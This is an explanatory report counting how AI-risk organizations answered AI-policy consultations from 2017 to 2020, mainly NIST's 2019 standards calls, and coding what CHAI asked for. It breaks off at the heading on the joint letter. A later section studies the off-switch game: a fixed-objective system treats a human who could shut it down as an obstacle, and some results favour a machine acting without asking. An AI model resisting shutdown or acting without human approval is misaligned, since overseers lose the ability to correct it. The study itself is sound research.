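# How AI-risk organizations responded to public consultations on AI policy, 2017–2020

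## The consultations and the organizations

Between 2017 and 2020, governments and international bodies wrote their first general rules and standards for artificial intelligence. Most of these aimed at "trustworthy AI", the official label for systems that have certain properties, such as accuracy, robustness, security, transparency and fairness. Many of the drafters held public consultations, which are official calls for anyone to submit written comments on a policy or a draft. The usual respondents are companies, trade associations, professional societies and civil-liberties groups.

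A smaller group, the AI-risk organizations, also had reason to respond. Their stated purposes include reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI (an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects) or working on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people want. By 2017 several of them had spent years on alignment, which most official lists left out. How often they wrote to the drafters, and what they asked for, may help explain why the early frameworks took the form they did.

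### From the call to the final text

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a nonregulatory agency of the Commerce Department, ran a typical consultation in 2019. An executive order of 11 February required NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in developing AI standards. On 1 May, NIST published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register (2019), the government's daily journal of notices. US agencies use RFIs to gather comments before they write a draft. NIST listed 18 topics and invited comments on anything else that would help. People could reply by email or letter. NIST promised to post every relevant comment unredacted, so outsiders can still check who wrote and what they wanted.

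The agency also held a workshop on 30 May, which NIST (2019) had announced together with the call. Comments were due the next day, but after several parties asked for more time, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a follow-up notice, extended the deadline to 10 June. Going by the dates in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards*, every comment from an AI-risk organization arrived in those ten extra days. NIST then drafted a plan, took comments on it in July, and finished it in August.

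The comments submitted in June and July served different purposes. In its May request, NIST had asked what standards would advance "trustworthy aspects (e.g., accuracy, transparency, security, privacy, and robustness)" of AI. Because these five properties were only examples, respondents could argue for others. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity took the opportunity to propose five ideas of their own for standards in their joint letter, *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019).

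By July there was a draft with line numbers, and a standards team at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commented on it in a table. The team asked to change "Prioritizing levels" to "Defining levels" in one heading, remove the quotation marks around a text box, and add a step to a list of how agencies should engage. A commenter can still add something at this stage, but the addition has to fit a structure that someone else has chosen, and the drafters have less time and less reason to rebuild it.

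Open questions do not guarantee that respondents will have influence, either. In September 2018 NITRD, the federal program for networking and information technology research, asked for ideas on updating the existing national AI research plan, which dated from 2016. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a summary from the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the June 2019 update kept most of the old plan and added one strategy, on public-private partnerships.

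When the European Commission published its White Paper in February 2020, it had chosen a direction for AI, an "ecosystem of trust", but had not yet written a law. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) could therefore still argue, in its *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, about how proportionate and flexible the eventual rules should be.

These were the main consultations of the period:

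| Dates | Who asked | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | UK House of Lords committee on AI | Economic, ethical and social effects of AI | Open questions |
| September–October 2018 | NITRD (US) | Update of the 2016 national AI research plan | Open questions about an existing text |
| November 2018–January 2019 | Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Export controls on emerging technologies | Before a draft rule |
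| Winter 2018–19 | UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | International cooperation on digital technology | Open questions |
| December 2018–February 2019 | European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI | Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI | Draft |
| May–June 2019 | NIST (US) | Federal role in AI standards | Open questions |
| July 2019 | NIST (US) | The same plan | Draft |
| January–March 2020 | Office of Management and Budget (US) | Guidance to agencies on regulating AI | Draft |
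| February–June 2020 | European Commission | White Paper on AI | Options before a law |

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, relied on an expert group to draft its AI principles of May 2019. Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, calls them the first international agreement of their kind.

### Alignment and its neighbors

Two researchers, Englander and Wang (2021), explained the alignment problem when they wrote to NIST about a later framework. They warned that advanced systems are liable to find novel solutions that satisfy the objective people gave them "but which may not satisfy what we actually want". By then, NIST's list of trustworthy properties had grown to include reliability, safety and the mitigation of harmful bias, but it still omitted alignment.

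An AI system can have all four of the listed properties and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, and measures success by the number of names on the list. The system learns that patients who get confusing appointment letters tend to give up, so it sends confusing letters. It is accurate because it correctly predicts who will drop out, reliable because it does the same thing every day, secure because no intruder can tamper with it, and robust because it copes with misspelled names and missing records. The list gets shorter but the patients stay ill, and a more robust version of the system would do more harm.

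In practice the border is less sharp. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system) as relevant to alignment, although its author had not followed that research closely enough to summarize it. The signatories of the joint letter to NIST describe AI safety as a matter of "model specification, oversight, and robustness". Specification, which means telling a system what it is supposed to achieve, is close to alignment, but robustness is not.

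Searching the comments for the word "alignment" would therefore miss requests that express the idea in other words. It would also return irrelevant uses, as in the same letter, where the word refers to bringing US work into line with international standards bodies. A response counts if it asked drafters to deal with systems that pursue the wrong goal, whatever terms it used.

### Who the organizations were

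The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilization, and existential risk became one of its core subjects. Its staff peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, according to the insider history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to FHI, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

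GovAI began inside FHI in 2017, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It described its purpose to NIST as reducing "global risks in the development of AI". In 2019 it had a core team of seven researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. Peter Cihon did most of GovAI's work on the joint letter. GovAI left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit. Its annual report for 2024 (GovAI, 2025) has a chapter on policy engagement.

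The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit from Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a broad mission of "safeguarding life" and steering new technologies well. It funds research and organizes meetings as much as it does research itself. In its first grant round, in 2015, FHI researchers alone received $1.8 million, and in 2017 FLI organized the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles. It continued writing to policy drafters afterwards, telling NIST in 2021 that a framework for managing AI risk should proactively ensure alignment.

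The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge started in 2012 and has outlasted FHI, which Sandberg calls its sibling. It studies risks that could lead to civilizational collapse or human extinction, including AI, pandemics and environmental damage. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) lists advice to the European expert group on its draft guidelines, to the US export-control bureau and to the UN panel, all within about five months.

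The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It was established with a £10 million grant, which the Oxford Martin School (2015) announced that December in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*. The directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities lists it as active. Whether it counts as an AI-risk organization is debatable, since its stated goal is to make the best of AI's opportunities in both the short and long term.

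The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. It aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that remain under human control even when they match or exceed human decision-making. CHAI (2022) counted nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five. Most of the researchers were students. *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a Founders Pledge profile for donors, reports that the center was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21. Even so, CHAI (2020) listed advising governments and international organizations among its activities. The center is still active, and its *Our People* page listed one affiliated professor as recruiting doctoral students for 2025.

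The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, focused more narrowly on alignment than any of the other groups. MIRI (2019) described its goal as understanding how to reliably "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals. Its research team was about to reach 20 people, its budget for the year was around $6 million, and it kept most of its current work private. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

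OpenAI is the borderline case because it studied alignment but also built the kind of product that the new rules would cover. In 2019 it employed around 100 people, who worked on advancing what AI systems can do, keeping those systems "aligned with human values", and policy. It had also just set up a company in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. OpenAI has since turned that company into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, whose share OpenAI expected to be worth more than $100 billion.

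Two other bodies are borderline cases. The Partnership on AI brings companies and civil-society groups together to write best practices, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University. A strict count of respondents includes only the AI-risk organizations, while a broad count adds OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and CSET.

These organizations were connected through staff and funding. In its 2019 report, GovAI lists one researcher under both GovAI and OpenAI and another under both GovAI and CSET, and it thanks FLI for funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who contributed to the joint letter for the Leverhulme Centre, had been an administrator at FHI and then the founding executive director of CSER. A letter from four institutions may therefore represent a handful of people who already knew one another. The numbers are small enough that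 it matters whether such a letter is counted as one submission or as several respondents.

### The claim under test

The early frameworks omit goal alignment, and a common explanation is that the people who studied it did not take part in the consultations. Sympathizers are among those who have complained about this absence, though their complaints are not evidence that taking part would have changed a text. In *Begging Pleading AI Orgs to Comment on NIST AI Risk* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, the author was "somewhat disheartened" by how seldom alignment and safety organizations commented at an early stage, when shifting the debate would be easy. The author begged groups including MIRI, CHAI, FHI, GovAI and OpenAI to write to NIST, but praised FLI for commenting often, sometimes together with CHAI.

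Cihon had made a related point in *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, observing that leading AI labs were "notably absent" from international standards bodies and urging people in the effective altruism community to get involved. But standards committee work requires attending meetings regularly, while responding to NIST's call took one email, so an organization could be absent from the committees and still respond to consultations.

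The claim combines two separate questions: whether AI-risk organizations responded to the consultations open to them, and whether they asked for alignment when they did. If they seldom responded, their absence remains a plausible reason that alignment is missing from the final texts. If they responded but wrote about other things, the explanation has to start with what they chose to ask for. If they clearly asked for alignment and the final texts still left it out, attention would shift to the drafters.

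In 2021, Englander and Wang told NIST that it should be "proactively reaching out" to AI safety researchers, and they named CHAI and CSET among the groups to contact. Both groups had already written to NIST in 2019. NIST's list of respondents to its call that year shows CSET under 31 May and CHAI under 7 June. MIRI is not on the list.

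## Counting the respondents: NIST's 2019 calls on AI standards

NIST asked for comments on AI standards twice in 2019, once with open questions and once with a draft, and posted the responses both times. In an appendix to the final plan, NIST (2019) reported 97 comments on the first call. Two came from AI-risk organizations (2.1 percent). Adding OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and CSET raises the count to five (5.2 percent).

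Counting each organization behind one joint letter separately can double the strict total, so it helps to set the rules before looking at the lists.

### The rules

There are two things to measure:

*Respondent share = submissions from a group ÷ all submissions to the consultation*

*Participation rate = consultations an organization answered ÷ consultations it could have answered*

A field's share of the respondents to a call can differ widely from its participation rate, which is how often its organizations respond. If a field has only three organizations and all three answer every call, their participation rate is 100 percent, but their respondent share is under 3 percent when a hundred companies also respond.

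The strict count includes an organization based on its stated purpose, regardless of what its letter asked for. If the count included only organizations whose letters discussed alignment, it could never show an AI-risk organization writing about something else. The Center for Human Compatible AI (CHAI) qualifies easily because it told NIST that its concern was making AI systems beneficial by design.

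OpenAI is harder to classify. OpenAI (2019) described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) benefits all of humanity. Read literally, that comes close to the strict definition, but OpenAI also had a developer's interest in the standards. It probably belongs in a count of alignment researchers, but not in a count of independent safety groups. Adding it to the strict count gives 3 of 97, or 3.1 percent.

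The other two respondents in the broad count have little in common. CSET (2019) included misspecified goals among the reasons an AI system might fail, while the Partnership on AI wrote mostly about tools that courts use to assess the risk posed by defendants. The broad count is useful as an upper estimate, but the respondents in it do not share an agenda.

The second decision is how to count joint letters. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent NIST a single document, and said they had worked together partly "to highlight the consensus of our remarks". NIST listed it as one entry. The argument for counting it once per signatory is that organizations should not lose credit for coordinating. But if each had sent its own copy, their share of the entries would have grown without NIST learning anything new.

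That last point is the best argument for counting the joint letter once. Another is that many of the 97 entries represent more than one body. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates standards work in the US, answered on behalf of its members, as ANSI (2019) announced. Business Roundtable (2019) wrote for its member chief executives. The Partnership on AI had more than 90 partner organizations, although its staff wrote the response and warned NIST not to read it as the view of any particular member. Nobody would split these entries by member, and splitting only the joint letter would favor the AI-risk side. A joint letter therefore counts as one submission in the respondent share, but each organization that signed it gets credit in the participation rate, because each did answer.

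The third decision is how to count repeat filings. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) appears three times on NIST's list, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll twice, and Ron Rudnicki of the research organization CUBRC four times, once with three co-authors. NIST's deadline extension did not cause these repeats, since the agency told people they need not resubmit, and each respondent's filings all carry the same date.

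One filing could become two entries in the list. Kroll (2019) emailed NIST an article on data governance with some comments, and said NIST could treat the email as a separate submission or as a preamble to the article. The list has two entries for Kroll. ACT-IAC, a council of government and industry technology staff, revised its comment on 10 June but has only one entry.

Merging repeats requires a rule about who the respondent is. James Schoening also appears three times, but he wrote for three different respondents: the Solid Community, a technical committee of the standards organization INCITS, and IEEE Work Study Centers. Merging entries by parent institution would be worse than merging them by correspondent. The University of California, Berkeley, accounts for Kroll's two entries, the CITRIS Policy Lab and CHAI, so one of the two AI-risk submissions would no longer be counted separately.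 The sensible unit is the smallest body in whose name someone wrote, or the person if they wrote for themselves.

The last decision is which total to divide by. Reasonable totals can differ widely, as they do for a more recent NIST consultation on the security of AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted just over 80 "substantive" comments, but the filings they link to have docket numbers as high as 532. If every number stands for a comment, an organization with one filing would have a share of a little over 1 percent on the first total and about 0.2 percent on the second. Researchers often clean such collections before analyzing them. Karakanta and Dorst (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, released a procedure for cleaning the letters on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then compared groups of senders.

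NIST's 2019 list needs less cleaning, but it covers only the comments that NIST posted. The agency had said it would leave out any with profanity or threats, so it may have received more. According to NIST's *Request for Information about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), the agency posted all relevant comments received by 10 June, but the list also includes later entries. Those from Hitachi, Accenture and the safety-testing organization UL are dated 11 June, and one from Silicon Valley Robotics, the only one NIST labeled late, is dated 17 June.

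The headline figures count all 97 entries, including repeats and late ones. This is the crudest choice, but it matches NIST's own total, and anyone can check it.

### The May–June list, recounted

NIST arranged the list in two columns, with 49 entries on the left and 48 on the right, where one cell is blank. The total matches the agency's figure of 97 and shows that NIST counted entries rather than organizations.

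Merging the repeats removes two entries from SIIA, one from Kroll and three from Rudnicki, which leaves 91 respondents. Excluding the four late respondents as well leaves 87. Counting the joint letter as four bodies instead of one raises the total from 91 to 94.

| Rule | Total | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries as posted | 97 | 2 (2.1%) | 5 (5.2%) |
| Repeats merged | 91 | 2 (2.2%) | 5 (5.5%) |
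| Repeats merged, late entries dropped | 87 | 2 (2.3%) | 5 (5.7%) |
| Repeats merged, joint letter split | 94 | 3 (3.2%) | 6 (6.4%) |
| The same, with the Leverhulme Centre as an AI-risk organization | 94 | 4 (4.3%) | 7 (7.4%) |

The definition of the group and the joint letter affect the strict share much more than the denominator does. Removing every repeat and every late entry changes that share by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

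Splitting the letter would also require deciding which of its four bodies are AI-risk organizations. GovAI describes itself as one. The Future of Life Institute has a broader mission, but its grants and conferences on AI safety qualify it. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Berkeley research center that helps people prepare for future information-security problems, does not qualify. The Leverhulme Centre is debatable, both because its purpose is broad and because the letter came from "certain researchers" there, not from the Centre itself. Counting the letter once avoids the question, because a single entry needs only one qualifying signatory and GovAI qualifies.

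The list also includes two digital-rights groups, which work on privacy, discrimination and civil liberties in technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2019), filed on 31 May, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), or CDT, filed on 10 June. Together they also make up 2.1 percent of the list.

### Who sent the other comments

NIST did not sort its respondents by type, and people could reasonably disagree about who belongs in each of the usual categories. In the table below, "industry" includes trade associations and consultancies, "academia" includes nonprofit research organizations, and "civil society" includes professional societies. People count as individuals only when NIST listed them without an affiliation.

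| Group | Entries | Share of 97 | After merging repeats | Share of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 53 | 54.6% | 51 | 56.0% |
| Academia and nonprofit research | 15 | 15.5% | 11 | 12.1% |
| Standards bodies | 10 | 10.3% | 10 | 11.0% |
| Civil society and professional societies | 9 | 9.3% | 9 | 9.9% |
| Individuals | 8 | 8.2% | 8 | 8.8% |
| Government | 2 | 2.1% | 2 | 2.2% |

Industry sent more than half of the comments, whether or not repeats are merged. Of its 53 entries, 35 came from companies, ranging from Google, Microsoft and Amazon to an insurance agency, and 18 came from associations. Merging repeats affects academia most, removing four of its 15 entries, because Rudnicki and Kroll each have more than one.

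Some respondents could be classified differently. The Consumer Technology Association is a trade association, but NIST's final plan also describes it as developing three AI standards. MITRE, the Aerospace Corporation and the Center for Naval Analyses are nonprofits that run research centers for the federal government. Counting those three as government would raise the government's entries from two to five and cut academia's to 12. The list gives HISDI only as an acronym, and its placement in industry is a guess. None of these changes would remove industry's majority.

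Civil society is also a mixed group. Four of its nine entries came from professional societies, including the American Medical Association and a section of the American Bar Association. The other five came from EPIC, CDT, the Partnership on AI, the World Institute on Disability and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose views differed widely from EPIC's. The Center for Data Innovation complained to NIST that worries about overseeing AI had held up useful discussion of standards. Because the category includes organizations with such different views, the number of civil-society entries is a poor guide to how many respondents wanted stricter rules.

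The table uses the standard categories, so the AI-risk organizations do not have a row of their own. CHAI and CSET are under academia, as is the joint letter, because three of the four bodies named in it are university centers. OpenAI is under industry, and the Partnership on AI is under civil society.

### The draft plan of July 2019

NIST released its draft on 2 July and took comments until the 19th. Its notice, *Draft for Public Review* (2019), asked people to use a template that required specific replacement text for each proposed change. Fewer respondents took part this time. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) has 43 entries, less than half as many as the first list.

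| Group | Entries | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23 | 53.5% |
| Academia and nonprofit research | 7 | 16.3% |
| Government | 7 | 16.3% |
| Standards bodies | 3 | 7.0% |
| Individuals | 3 | 7.0% |
| Civil society and professional societies | 0 | 0% |

The joint group responded again under the same four names, and its filing is the only one in the strict count, or 2.3 percent of the total. CSET also responded again, which brings the broad count to two, or 4.7 percent. CHAI, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI, EPIC and CDT are not among the respondents.

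Most respondents to the first call did not answer the second, so those absences don't necessarily show a loss of interest. Of the 91 who answered the first call, only 22 appear on the second list, and Google and Amazon are not among them. Seventeen of the 51 industry respondents returned, but none of the nine from civil society did. One of the two entries in the strict count appears again, which is a higher rate than average, but with only two entries that could easily be chance.

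Government agencies sent seven entries instead of two. The number depends partly on how each agency files its comments. The GSA, which handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government, combined remarks from several named employees in one filing. The Department of Homeland Security has one entry under its own name, one from its Transportation Security Administration, and one from its office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Merging those three would reduce the total to 41 and raise the strict share to 2.4 percent. Leaving out all seven government entries, on the grounds that a public consultation is meant to hear from people outside government, would raise it to 2.8 percent.

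NIST used a looser count in its August press release, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, where it reported comments on the draft from "more than 40 organizations in industry, academia and government". Of the 43 entries, 40 carry the name of an organization. Three of those 40 are from Homeland Security and one names four bodies, so whether the total exceeds 40 depends on how one counts them. NIST's description left out civil society, which was accurate.

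### Mistakes that are easy to make

The joint letter is one of the 97 comments, though it names four bodies. The easiest mistake is to count those bodies separately, add CHAI, and report that AI-risk organizations sent 5 of 97 comments, or 5.2 percent. This compares a number of bodies with a number of documents, and it treats a cybersecurity center as an AI-risk organization. The mistake is hard to spot because the broad count gives the same figure.

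The July filing by the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) could lead to a similar mistake, because it is one submission containing ten numbered comments. The Homeland Security filing that dealt with line edits has at least 23.

Searching the lists by name causes other problems. A search for "Future of Humanity Institute" returns nothing, although GovAI was part of the institute at the time. A search for "ACT" returns two unrelated bodies, the technology council ACT-IAC and a trade association for app developers. NIST also listed some organizations under the person who sent the email, so the first entry for EPIC's comment begins with the name of its international counsel, and the Partnership on AI's begins with Lisa Dyer. A program that sorted entries by their first words would classify both as individuals. Filtering by date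 would also drop one July commenter, Carlos Jimenez-Gomez, because NIST's list dates the comment to 2013.

Organizations' own announcements can mislead too. When NIST published the final plan, EPIC's *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards* (2019) said that EPIC had "filed comments on the NIST plan", which sounds like a response to the July draft. But EPIC is not on the July list, and the recommendations the announcement describes, adopting the OECD principles and a set of guidelines EPIC supported, are the ones in EPIC's May comment. Counting from press releases would therefore give EPIC a second submission that NIST's records do not support.

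### How often each organization answered

An organization's participation rate should be calculated from only the calls it could have answered. Organizations from any country could respond in 2019, because anyone could write to NIST and the Federal Register notice explicitly included international organizations. But an organization may be too new to have answered a particular call. In June 2019 CHAI described CSET as "recently formed", so it would be unfair to mark CSET down for missing a consultation in 2017. All of the organizations below existed in time for both NIST calls.

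| Organization | May–June request | July draft | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Joint letter | Joint filing | 2 of 2 |
| Future of Life Institute | Joint letter | Joint filing | 2 of 2 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Two researchers | The same two | 0 of 2 or 2 of 2 |
| CHAI | Own letter | None | 1 of 2 |
| CSER | None | None | 0 of 2 |
| MIRI | None | None | 0 of 2 |
| CSET | Own letter | Own filing | 2 of 2 |
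| OpenAI | Own letter | None | 1 of 2 |
| Partnership on AI | Own letter | None | 1 of 2 |
| EPIC | Own letter | None | 1 of 2 |
| CDT | Own letter | None | 1 of 2 |

The Future of Humanity Institute has no row because GovAI was its governance team, and a separate row would credit the same people twice.

The first six organizations had 12 chances to respond between them. They took five (42 percent), or seven (58 percent) if the Leverhulme researchers' responses count as the Centre's. Three or four of the six responded to the first call. Their 2 percent share of respondents makes their participation look lower than it was. The share was small mainly because there were few of them and many companies.

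Two calls are too few to say much about any single organization, since one overlooked email halves its response rate. The pooled rate also depends on which organizations are in the table, and adding smaller groups would lower it. For example, AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, were both active in 2019, but neither appears on either of NIST's lists.

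## What they asked NIST to write

The June 2019 letters from CHAI, OpenAI, and the joint group that included GovAI each run to several pages and mix explanation with requests. How hard each group pressed NIST on alignment depends on what it asked the agency to do, so counting the letters shows little.

### Sorting the requests

A request is any passage in which an organization asks NIST, or another part of the federal government, to write, fund, check or require something. Soft suggestions ("NIST may want to...") count, but definitions and explanations of how AI works do not. A request that appears under several questions counts once. Each request gets one of four codes, which the table illustrates with invented requests about a system that manages a hospital's waiting list.

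| Code | Test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Does it deal with what the system is trying to achieve, and whether people want that? | Check that the system is trying to get patients treated, and not just to shorten the list |
| Related property | Does it deal with side effects, specification or human oversight? | Record what else changes when the list gets shorter |
| Other property | Does it deal with another technical property, such as robustness or transparency? | Certify that the system copes with misspelled names |
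| Process | Does it ask people to test, fund, publish, buy or meet? | Pay for research on hospital systems |

A request that fits more than one row belongs in the highest of those rows. Checklists, audits and disclosures are classified by what people would have to examine. Requests about money, staff, meetings or purchasing count as process whatever their topic, because a budget for "AI safety" doesn't specify which part of safety the money is for.

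### The standard model and assistance games

In its first question, NIST asked which technical standards for AI already existed. The Center for Human Compatible AI answered that the whole field followed an unstated one. In this "standard model", people choose an objective, and the machine takes it as given and finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner minimizes cost, a chess program maximizes its chance of winning, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximizes its expected reward. Statistics, control theory and operations research use the same model.

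CHAI called this a mistake in framing, because people cannot write down everything they care about and do not know some of their own preferences until they have had enough experience. It warned that a machine that optimizes an incomplete objective can produce arbitrarily bad results. For example, it said that social media algorithms that learned to maximize clicks had already done serious harm. It expected the problem to grow as machines became more capable.

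It offered the assistance game as the alternative, a model from game theory in which one player (usually a machine) helps another (usually a person). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the idea as three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behavior. The standard model is an extreme case in which the machine knows from the start exactly what the person wants.

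CHAI told NIST that in an assistance game, the machine defers to the human "in a mathematically provable sense" and lets people shut it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest proof. A robot moves first and can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

As an illustration, a hospital's scheduling system has found a batch of appointments that look like duplicates, and it could cancel them. It assigns a 70 percent probability to the cancellations helping patients, worth +10, and a 30 percent probability to their hurting patients, worth −20, because some of the "duplicates" may be follow-up visits. A booking clerk knows whether the cancellations would help or hurt. The system and the clerk have the same payoff.

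| Choice | If cancelling helps (70%) | If cancelling hurts (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +7 |

Cancelling at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, which is slightly better than switching off. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7, because the clerk stops the cancellations exactly when they would do harm. The system gains 6 by leaving the decision to the clerk.

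Now suppose the designers give the system a fixed objective that values the batch at +1, the average. If the system waits, it gets +1 when the clerk agrees and 0 when she refuses. Waiting is never better than acting, and it is worse if there is any chance she will refuse. The system can't treat a refusal as a sign that it had the value wrong, so the clerk can only be an obstacle to its objective.

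Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain from waiting as

*Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)*

Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability the human allows it, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be above or below zero. In the hospital, Δ = 7 − 1 = 6.

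The result depends on how good the human's decisions are. Suppose the clerk makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the cancellations are helpful or harmful. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13*e*, so it is still better unless she is wrong more than about 46 percent of the time. But if the system is 99 percent sure that the cancellations will help, cancelling at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect clerk is worth 9.9. In that case, cancelling at once is better if the clerk is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time.

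Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this problem themselves. Their example was a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, since a machine with too little idea of what people want cannot do much for them.

Later papers added more conditions. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that a machine might mishear the human's answer. The machine might also see no value in asking if it follows a decision rule other than maximizing expected utility or thinks it could update its beliefs incorrectly.

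*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues at CHAI, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system she has, while her assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always waits for permission, their average payoff is at most 1. If it runs code for the older version without asking and waits only when the code is for the newer version, they average 1.75. So a machine that shares a rational person's goals can still do best by sometimes acting without asking.

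CHAI's short account for NIST left out such conditions, although it mentioned human imperfection as a subject of its current research. There was also little that a standards body could have tested in 2019. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that earlier experiments used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. Their assistant helped players build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It cut a simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158 and built about 27 percent of each structure itself.

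Assistance games are still hard to solve in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that researchers largely consider them computationally intractable, then give an exact solution for one special class. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for finding near-optimal strategies in another version. If NIST had required assistance games in 2019, nobody would have known how to build them at a useful scale.

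### CHAI's requests

The closest CHAI came to asking for that was at the end of its answer to the first question, where it proposed a new kind of outside audit. Auditors would work out what a system can affect, define benefit and harm for any change it could make (including changes to people's minds), and check whether the system is beneficial. CHAI wanted questions like these to be part of the "technical definitions of success" for AI systems.

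An audit of this kind could catch a system with the wrong goal, so it goes under goals. It is a borderline case because the auditors would be looking at results, and a system with the right goal but bad data would also fail. The auditors would not necessarily be able to tell which problem the system had.

CHAI made its main requests under the third question, which asked what standards were needed. It wanted three new types:

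- *Published deliberation of side effects.* Anyone deploying an AI system in the United States would have to publish an account of its possible harms to individuals and society. CHAI compared this to the safety evidence that drug companies must provide and to environmental impact reports. It also wanted funders to reward researchers for being frank about risks. The National Science Foundation already required a statement of "broader impacts" in every proposal, but applicants only had to discuss the benefits.
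- *User cohort audits.* Companies with a large number of American users would have to pay outside auditors to study what the software did to them. As an example, CHAI described studies lasting from one month to ten years, which would look at addiction, memory, attention, literacy and how well people worked with others. Where a company could randomize something, such as who saw its advertising, the auditors could measure causes as well as correlations.
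- *Responsible publication standards.* Universities and companies would set up committees, like those that review experiments on human subjects, to help researchers decide whether a result was too easy to misuse. OpenAI had recently withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2 for this reason. CHAI praised the precedent, but noted the criticism that if the weights were dangerous, publishing the algorithms may have been unwise too.

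The publication committees count as process. The other two count as related properties, because auditors and companies would have to look at side effects. CHAI used "side effects" broadly to include both addiction to an app, which could result from an objective such as maximizing clicks, and the misuse of research by other people, which is unrelated to the system's objective.

The eighth question in the Federal Register, on trustworthy properties, was a natural place to bring up alignment. CHAI answered in one short paragraph. It recommended red teaming, a cybersecurity practice in which people other than the developers test a system, to assess safety, transparency, security, privacy and robustness. This is NIST's list with safety in place of accuracy. CHAI did not add alignment to the list or mention uncertainty about objectives again.

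In its answers to later questions, CHAI also asked for international standards, including ones that would help governments track AI hardware, and for more federal money for research on safety, transparency and human-AI interaction. It asked the government to hire more computer scientists as senior advisers and to consult experts outside the private sector. It suggested that federal endorsement of principles such as "AI safety" would attract researchers to those topics, and said that the government could demand safety, accountability and transparency in the technology it buys.

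NIST could have granted all ten requests without writing assistance games into a standard. There is a reasonable case for asking this way. Auditors could use a cohort study to show that an app harms its users without having a theory of its objective, and a rule about effects would still make sense after the technology changed. But the auditors would find the harm only after it had happened, and CHAI's complaint was about how engineers design the systems. A NIST drafter who agreed with that complaint would have had only the audit proposal to work from.

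### The joint letter

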